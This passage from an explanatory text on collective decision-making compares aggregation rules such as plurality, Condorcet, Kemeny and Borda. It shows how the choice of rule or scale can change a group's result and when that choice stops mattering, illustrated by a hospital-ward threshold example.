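The choice of scale can also change the result. The mirror group's reports correspond to p values of infinity, infinity, infinity, 5 and 1. If the analyst places them on the scale 1 − 1/p² instead, the solution falls from 2.87 to about 2.1, and on the scale 1 − 1/√p it rises to about 5.3. The solution for the first group is p = 1 on all three scales. Self-consistency therefore gives the analyst as much power over the result as averaging does, and it adds a bias of its own.

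### When the regress does no harm

A group doesn't need to justify one rule above all others if every rule it considers reasonable gives the same answer. *Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz et al., 2022) similarly argues that the regress should not be a problem in practice, because people's preferences about rules have limited complexity and follow some coherent principles.

It is easy to check whether the rules agree for a particular set of reports. The table shows the results of applying several rules to Example 2 and to a version in which three of the nine have joined the egalitarians.

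| Rule | 11 for E, 9 for M | 14 for E, 6 for M |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | E | E |
| Condorcet | E | E |
| Kemeny (smallest total disagreement) | E | E |
| Median | E | E |
| Convergence voting | M | E |
| Borda | M | E |
| Smallest largest disagreement | M | M |

With eleven egalitarians, the choice of rule decides the result. With fourteen, six of the seven rules select E, so a group that accepts only those six no longer needs to choose among them. The seventh would still select M with a thousand egalitarians and one dissenter, so anyone who considers it reasonable can continue the dispute however large the majority.

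The group must still decide which rules count as reasonable, but this is easier than agreeing on a single rule. It is better to decide this before collecting the reports, because otherwise members can dismiss a rule as unreasonable once they see that it goes against them.

If the rules select different principles, the group can check whether those principles lead to different decisions. Suppose the five judgements used earlier (0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1) measure support for a new hospital ward. M, treated as p = 2, gives a consensus of 0.24, and E gives 0.5. If the hospital builds a ward only when the consensus is above 0.6, it won't build this one under either principle, so the group doesn't need to choose between them. If the threshold is 0.4, the hospital will build the ward under E but not under M, so the group has to choose.
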